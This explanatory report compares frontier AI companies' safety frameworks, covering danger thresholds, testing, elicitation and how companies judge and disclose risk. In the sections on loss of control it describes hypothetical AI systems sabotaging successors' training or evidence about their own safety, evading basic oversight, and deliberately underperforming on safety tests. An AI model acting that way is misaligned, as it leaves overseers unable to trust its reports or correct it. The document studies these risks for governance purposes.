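# Voluntary safety frameworks at frontier AI companies: danger thresholds, internal use of models, and what outsiders can check

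## What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Companies give these documents different titles. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these documents concentrate on a narrow range of harms. Anthropic's first version covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left misinformation, bias and privacy to the company's other work.

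Companies wanted a separate document because a developer cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Strong precautions against every possibility would be expensive and often pointless, but waiting until the power appeared in customers' use could be disastrous. In a framework, a company tries to decide beforehand what it will do if a model develops a dangerous capability.

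### The if-then promise

The basic promise in a frontier safety framework is that if a model has capability X, the company will delay release or further development until it has protections Y in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea and later led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example concerns biological and chemical weapons. The "if" is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser, coaching a malicious person until that person had a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A company with such a model may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice out of it. The company must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would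 be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A company that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Part of the attraction is political, because people who expect this capability within a year can agree to the same promise as people who doubt it will ever arrive. The first group expects the promise to produce real protections soon, while the doubters expect it to require little more than some testing. The promise also gives a company's engineers a deadline, since they must have the protections ready by the time models are forecast to reach the capability.

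But the promise is only as good as the definitions of X and Y. "Substantial chance", "determined" and "reliably" all require judgement, and Karnofsky wrote his example without the commercial and legal pressures that shape a corporate policy.

### Where the frameworks came from

ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, developed the idea in 2023. The team soon became METR, an independent nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) credited the team when it put the first framework into effect on 19 September. Anthropic based the framework's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, for models with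 early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause if it became able to build stronger models faster than it could protect them. Unlike biosafety levels, which refer to pathogens that already exist, the higher ASLs described systems nobody had built, and the company admitted to "building the airplane while flying it".

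Ahead of the November 2023 summit, government ministers also asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government explained the request in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. In biology, a model was graded "high" if, for example, it gave meaningfully better help that enabled someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate course to create a known threat. OpenAI then graded each model again with its protections in place. It could deploy a model only if this second grade was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the grade was high or lower.

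Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. It described "Critical Capability Levels" at which models might pose severe risks and listed possible protections but, as Karnofsky noted, did not tie particular protections to particular levels. If a model reached the warning marks before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests, so the framework did not commit it to pausing.

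According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these three were the only detailed policies when the British and South Korean governments gathered AI companies at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

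The signatories' central promise was to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, without adequate protection, would become "intolerable". Each company would explain how it had chosen its thresholds, give concrete examples, and monitor how close its models came to them. Governments and other trusted parties would have some input, and it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. If no protection could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

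That is a strong promise on paper, but the companies kept the power to decide what counted as intolerable. They could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. They could also withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed its public value. The commitments do not provide for an inspector or penalties.

### Which companies have one

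Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies and compares their frameworks. The table below gives METR's findings, as of December 2025, on the elements closest to the if-then promise.

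| Company | Framework | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
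| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | No | No |

So the usual count of twelve makes the field look a little better than it is. Only six of the documents had a threshold, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Cohere's has none of the three and covers topics such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The entries for Anthropic describe version 2.2 of its policy, which still had the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026.

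Newer versions have since replaced some of these. Anthropic's version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI still uses version 2, from April 2025, but is revising it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026).

By December 2025, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that six had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades nine companies, still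 found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai) and urged Mistral to publish one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed at Seoul, had none either.

### The working parts

Most frameworks run through the same sequence: a threshold, a test, a set of safeguards, a decision and some form of disclosure.

A capability threshold is a written description of a model ability that calls for stronger protection or further analysis. Many thresholds depend on *uplift*, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model compared with other available means. Measured uplift depends heavily on which other means are included in the comparison. In 2023, Anthropic measured uplift against search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. Including them would have let every company excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

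Then the company has to find out whether a model has the ability. The ideal experiment would ask untrained volunteers to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group working without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism or, far more often, sets of expert questions. Most of these are easier than the real task, so a poor score is decent evidence that the model is not dangerous, but a good score doesn't settle whether it is. Some companies therefore act at an earlier alert threshold, so that protections are ready before a model reaches the capability itself. Testers must also try to draw out the model's best performance, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe.

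Safeguards are any measures that lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and securing the weights against theft. The safeguards a company needs depend partly on where the model is running. *External deployment* means making a model available to customers or the public. *Internal deployment* means using it inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Anthropic's 2023 policy applied its deployment measures to both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

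The company itself then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes this as a second threshold. A model crosses the first, the capability threshold, if it could enable extreme harm when released without safeguards. The second concerns residual risk, the danger that remains with the safeguards working, and determines whether the company may release the model or train it further. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave an internal Safety Advisory Group the job of advising the leadership and the board.

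Finally, the company makes some of what it did public, usually in a *system card*, a report on tests and safeguards that comes out with a model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to producing a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports go further than system cards because they assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead. They also cover internally used models that Anthropic judges to add significant risk beyond that of its public models.

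### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic describes its policy on its website as "a voluntary framework". The policy is voluntary in that the company decides whether to publish it, writes and interprets the text, amends it when it sees fit, and is largely responsible for enforcing it.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk, and explained that the delay had produced better tests. The new version of the policy extended the limit to six months. The explanation is reasonable, and the public knows about the lapse only because Anthropic disclosed it, but the same company found the breach, assessed how serious it was and rewrote the rule.

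Companies amend their frameworks often. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of this is healthy, and Williams and Freund argue that frameworks have to change as models do. But companies can also use amendments to weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

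To enforce its framework, Anthropic has an officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Williams and Freund still conclude that the arrangement rests largely on self-reporting, because the company sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress towards them.

The word "voluntary" is also less accurate than it was in 2023. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Under the California law, each developer still defines its own thresholds.

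## How the danger thresholds are worded

Companies set danger thresholds by working backwards from a harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, explains the method most clearly. The company picks a severe harm, identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could help cause it, and sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so.

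For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One path to such harm is a terrorist releasing a known pathogen. OpenAI divides this path into five stages: having the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. A person without training would be stopped by a lack of expertise, including practical knowledge of what to do when a laboratory procedure fails. A dangerous model would at least have to supply that expertise to a novice, and OpenAI's lower biology threshold describes a model that can.

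OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. The measurement condition can leave even a large danger without a threshold because it is hard to test. When OpenAI took nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list in April 2025, one of its reasons was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

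Companies also define the harms they cover differently. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". This seems a higher threshold than OpenAI's thousands of casualties, although Anthropic gives no figures. Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but gives no figures for either. OpenAI warns in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for legal compliance, that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

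### Capability, warning and tolerance

Capability thresholds and the alert thresholds that come before them describe what a model can do without safeguards. *Risk tolerance* is the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept once safeguards are in place.

Suppose a new model scores high enough on a set of expert virology questions to cross an alert threshold, so the company looks more closely. If specialists conclude that the model could coach a novice through making a weapon, it has also crossed a capability threshold. The company may still release it if refusals, monitoring and account checks bring the chance of an attack within its risk tolerance.

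The frameworks describe dangerous capabilities in some detail but are vague about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at "an acceptable level" and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. None of the three companies defines these phrases with a probability, so two reviewers could agree that a model added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and still disagree about whether the framework allowed its release.

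If a model has reached none of the capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework, the company considers the model's risk acceptable, so the framework requires no further review of its safeguards.

Early warning works differently at each company. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its main ones because a model might cross a main threshold before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the main one, the company may move the alert threshold. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the "indicative threshold", a score on an automated test that OpenAI fixes in advance. Reaching it suggests that the model may already have the dangerous ability, so it gives less notice than Google DeepMind's alert. Anthropic once kept a fixed sixfold buffer between its models and its thresholds, but dropped it in 2024 because it did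 not think the science of testing could support a precise figure.

### Which dangers have a threshold

OpenAI has two levels in each area it tracks. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which concern severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic has four thresholds and does not rank them.

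| Danger | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds: non-novel and novel weapons | High and Critical | One TCL and one CCL, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One CCL |
| Manipulation of people | None | None | One CCL, marked exploratory |
| Models that escape or undermine human control | One threshold: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | None, but several areas under research | One TCL |
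| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two CCLs |

All three companies have thresholds for biology and automated research, but only some have thresholds for the other risks in the table. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025, judging that it did not meet the five conditions and that many of its problems needed society-wide responses. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably result in severe harm. The company describes the research behind this threshold as very young.

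### Biological and chemical weapons

The biology thresholds all describe a model helping someone who wants a weapon, but they differ in whom the model helps, what that help is compared with, and how bad the result must be.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
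| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creation of a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
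| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Not stated | A new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, or full production of a regulated or new one |

Anthropic and OpenAI base their lower thresholds on almost the same kind of person, someone with some science background but no specialist training. Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources instead. A trained microbiologist with little money has low resources but isn't a novice, so a model useful only to such a person might meet Google DeepMind's threshold but not the lower thresholds at the other two companies.

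The thresholds also differ in how much of an attack the model must help with. OpenAI's High threshold concerns creating a threat, while Anthropic's concerns creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. Taken literally, these wordings mean that a model that was excellent at helping with laboratory work but useless for dispersal would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

None of the companies says how much help a model must give to reach a danger threshold. Anthropic writes "significantly help" and OpenAI writes "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which is another term for uplift. A tester can't tell from either phrase whether raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% would count, or whether it would have to reach 20%.

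The baseline is easier to identify, and the choice matters because a company that compared each new model only with the previous one might find every step harmless while the total danger kept growing. A fixed baseline captures the whole increase. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so in practice it is close to Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons makes a new model's added danger look slightly smaller, because it assumes attackers already have the best chatbots of that year.

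With a fixed baseline, competitors' models don't affect whether a new model reaches the capability threshold. But Google DeepMind may consider what other companies' public models can do when it decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, so a competitor's dangerous model can make the new model's release easier to justify.

Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" also makes probability part of the threshold, because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one percentage point, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. It is unclear whether "severe scale" refers to the 100,000 deaths in the attack or the 1,000 expected deaths, and the company does not say how much harm counts as severe.

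The upper thresholds concern weapons that do not yet exist. Anthropic revised its wording in May 2026, and it is now the most concrete in the biology group. It describes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programmes but lacks a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist at every stage from designing the biological agent to spreading it. An assessor can at least ask which specialist the model would replace.

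A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop something comparable to a new agent in the top danger category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which covers agents with high mortality that spread easily. It also reaches that level if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no equivalent of this second criterion, since their biology thresholds all describe help to people.

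### Cyberattacks and loss of control

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that defenders do not yet know about) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

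*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of these levels, called the High wording vague and objected to its reliance on automation, because models might enormously boost human hackers well before they could automate the hackers' work. Google DeepMind's wording avoids this good objection. Its cyber CCL requires only enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, even if people still carry out the attacks. However, it doesn't describe any model behavior that a tester could observe, whereas OpenAI's wording at least gives testers automated attacks to watch for.

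The same critic thought OpenAI's Critical level sounded extremely high. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached it. The company restated the threshold in plainer words, saying that with suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. This wording omits "of all severity levels", so it is a somewhat easier standard to meet than the framework's. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework two weeks before the announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

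Misalignment risk comes from the model itself, which may pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It requires only that such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. In the near term, Anthropic mainly has in mind systems used inside AI companies, where they might interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety.

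This threshold depends partly on reliance and access, so a company could cross it just by giving an existing model more responsibility. Anthropic accordingly titles the column "Capability or usage threshold".

Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold depends only on a model's abilities. A model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Both "cannot rule out" and Anthropic's "plausible" require much less evidence than the biology thresholds, because nobody has to show that the model can do the damage. The companies rank the danger differently. Anthropic ties it to global catastrophe, while Google DeepMind classes it as significant but not severe harm and covers severe harm from misalignment in its thresholds on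 automated research.

OpenAI has no threshold here. It lists the relevant abilities as research categories, including acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming on safety tests, and undermining safeguards. It wants better accounts of how these abilities would lead to harm before it sets thresholds for them.

### Automated AI research

All three companies worry about AI that can do AI research because it could bring on every other danger faster than people can prepare. Anthropic's threshold in principle covers any field where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons, but for now the company assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress,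 which it defines as double the normal rate.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power 3 times as effective. Together these give a 9× "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81×, so to double the rate, a company would have to achieve 81× in a single year.

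Doubling the rate of progress turns an ordinary yearly factor of 9 into 81, not 18, because this kind of progress compounds. In general, a yearly factor of *g* becomes *g*². A year of 18× progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal, since log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.3.

Anthropic stresses that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. By its own figures, half of ordinary progress comes from extra computing power, which more productive researchers do not automatically supply. If doubled productivity doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from 3× to 9× a year, and computing power still grew 3×, the total would be 27×, or one and a half times the normal rate. Reaching 81×, double the normal rate, would require algorithms to improve 27× in a year, three times their usual pace. Even 9× is optimistic, because more productive researchers would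 still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

The comparison must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

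In July 2026, Anthropic decided that AI systems would not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if good ideas were running out, progress might slow to 3× a year without AI but stay at 9× with it. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since 9× is two successive 3× gains. Anthropic would not count this because the overall rate would be no faster than before, and the slowdown might keep cancelling out the help from AI. This fits the company's aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement. But it also means that AI could account for half of a company's progress without meeting the acceleration test. The threshold could then be crossed only under the test about replacing researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

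OpenAI has an earlier threshold for self-improvement, called High. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is close to the productivity measure that Anthropic rejects for its own threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research scientist or progress fast enough, for several months, to produce a full generation of improvement, such as that from its o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. On speed alone, Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate comes well before OpenAI's Critical level of five times.

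Google DeepMind's acceleration CCL sets no multiple. It applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates. Read literally, a model can reach this CCL only after the acceleration has happened, whereas Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects. Google DeepMind's other research CCL applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. A system that did the same work at four times the cost of human researchers would be cheap enough for Anthropic's replacement test but probably too expensive for Google DeepMind's.

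### Meta's outcomes and xAI's scores

Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, began with different designs, and both have since changed them.

Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes because it expects the catastrophes it wants to prevent to stay much the same while the abilities of models keep changing. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* links each outcome to one or more "threat scenarios", and each scenario to the abilities that would make it possible. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In its main scenario, small groups learn to carry out complex laboratory work. The model abilities that would make this possible include PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts.

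Some of Meta's scenarios are more specific than anything in the three larger frameworks. One cyber scenario involves flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. Meta also includes fraud on a massive scale, in which AI systems groom victims and move the money.

A model is "high" risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and nothing can reduce the risk in the planned setting. The second condition for "critical" mixes a capability threshold with risk tolerance, because the rating depends on both what the model can do and how well safeguards would work.

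In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. This test was demanding because a model would not meet it if people could get the same help elsewhere. Meta replaced this version in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new wording, "substantially contribute", should catch models earlier. However, Meta's commitment at the critical level became less definite. Meta used to say that it would stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk, and now says that it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

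Meta's design differs less from the others in practice than on paper. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes the company's high-risk threshold as "defined in terms of model capabilities". Starting from outcomes affects which abilities Meta looks for, but someone still has to judge whether the model has them.

xAI tried to remove some of that judgement by using scores on standard tests. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, set out a table of benchmarks with a threshold for each. For a test of practical virology skills, the example threshold was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and the best language models of the time already scored 35.4%. The 15% was presumably a ceiling for Grok with its safeguards on, since the best models had passed it long before. xAI left the final choice of tests and numbers to a later version.

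xAI's framework, in force by August 2025, promised "quantitative thresholds" (xAI, 2025). Under one of them, xAI would deploy a system if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts what it believes. This threshold sets how much risk xAI will tolerate and doesn't measure the model's capabilities. It is also very lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

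The advantage of a numerical threshold is that two people who run the same test can agree on whether a model has crossed it. But the number is useful only if the test resembles the danger, and xAI's example shows how easily a company can set a precise threshold on a test that measures the wrong thing.

xAI has since moved away from published scores. In December 2025, xAI (2025) still named WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, among its benchmarks. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 names no benchmark and gives no score. In it, xAI (2026) mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" for each kind of danger but does not state them. The company will go ahead with a model if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", after an overall judgement of all the evidence.

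## How a company decides that a threshold has been crossed

A company decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by testing it, comparing the scores with cutoffs it set beforehand, and asking senior staff to judge what the results mean. Their judgement matters most when a model does well on the tests but nobody knows whether it could do the dangerous task the tests are meant to approximate. Anthropic faced this situation with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

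### When a test is due

Under version 2.2 of its policy, which applied to both models, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model qualified if it had four times the *effective compute*, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up. Effective compute counts both training compute and better algorithms, so a fourfold increase means the new model performs as well as the old design would with four times the training compute. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, so the policy required no new tests. The company ran some automated ones anyway.

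Under version 3.4, Anthropic now publishes a separate analysis, besides its regular Risk Reports, when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. Version 3.4 has no such multiple to define "significantly", so the company has more freedom to decide when an analysis is due.

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI staff will use it. A change in the conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, can also require a test. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

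Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, although it may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It reassesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff therefore have to estimate what a full assessment would find before deciding whether to do one, and they may run lighter versions of the tests to inform that estimate.

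### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test about weapons, however much it knows. Testers therefore try to draw out its best performance, a practice called *elicitation*. Anthropic tests versions without safety training because it assumes attackers may get around the refusals or steal the weights. Its testers also give the model tools, several attempts, and software that helps it work through long tasks. OpenAI uses the model's most powerful settings and a version that almost never refuses.

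According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, testers examined several snapshots of the model from different points in training. Some were better at biology and others at hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic counted the best score that any snapshot achieved, so its final assessment could describe a stronger model than any that existed, but it is sensible to err toward overestimating a model's abilities.

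Elicitation can still fail in ways that are hard to foresee. In 2025, Anthropic found that its finished, safety-trained models scored higher on one virology test than the versions without safety training, which were supposed to show the models' maximum capability. A year earlier, it had found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model's score on a task depends on the method testers use, and its full ability is the highest score it would get with any method an attacker might use. Testers try only some of those methods, so their best score may fall short of that maximum. It can exceed the maximum only through lucky runs or questions the model had already seen in training. People also keep finding better methods after a model's release, so the same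 weights can become more dangerous over time.

The lower bound applies only to the tested task, which is usually easier than making a weapon, so a high score can still make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

### Room for error

A company needs a safety margin between the test scores it accepts and the level of ability it considers dangerous, because testers miss things and models improve between tests. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was meant to provide this margin. If a model was at least a sixfold increase in effective compute below a threshold, and the next test was due after a fourfold increase, the model would still be at least a 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4) below the threshold at that test.

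Nobody could measure that distance reliably, so Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal staff forecasts of how much scores would rise before the next round with more training and better elicitation. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also limit the increase to less than the usual fourfold until stronger protections were in place. Google DeepMind may test more often if fast progress is using up its buffer.

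Anthropic also built room for error into individual tests. On its long virology tasks, a score below 50% helped rule out dangerous ability, and a score above 80% counted as evidence for it. Scores in between called for more investigation.

### "No evidence" and "ruled out"

When a company says it found no evidence that a model is dangerous, it is describing only the results of the tests it ran. Saying that it can rule out danger is a much stronger claim, because that requires tests that would probably have found the danger if it were there.

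How much a negative test result should reassure a company depends on how reliably the tests catch dangerous models. Suppose, for illustration, that experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and the tests then find nothing. If the tests would catch a dangerous model 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 15%. If they would catch it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. In both cases, the company could truthfully report that it found "no evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold.

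Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. To keep its ordinary protections for a model, Anthropic had to show that it had covered the most likely routes to harm, that its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from it. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead discusses in each Risk Report whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold.

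OpenAI requires less of itself. If a model's scores on the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude without further testing that the model has not reached High or Critical. The group can also order a "deep dive", which may include work with human experts, outside testers or laboratory studies. Even when a score exceeds its threshold, the group makes an overall judgement that considers the quality of the test.

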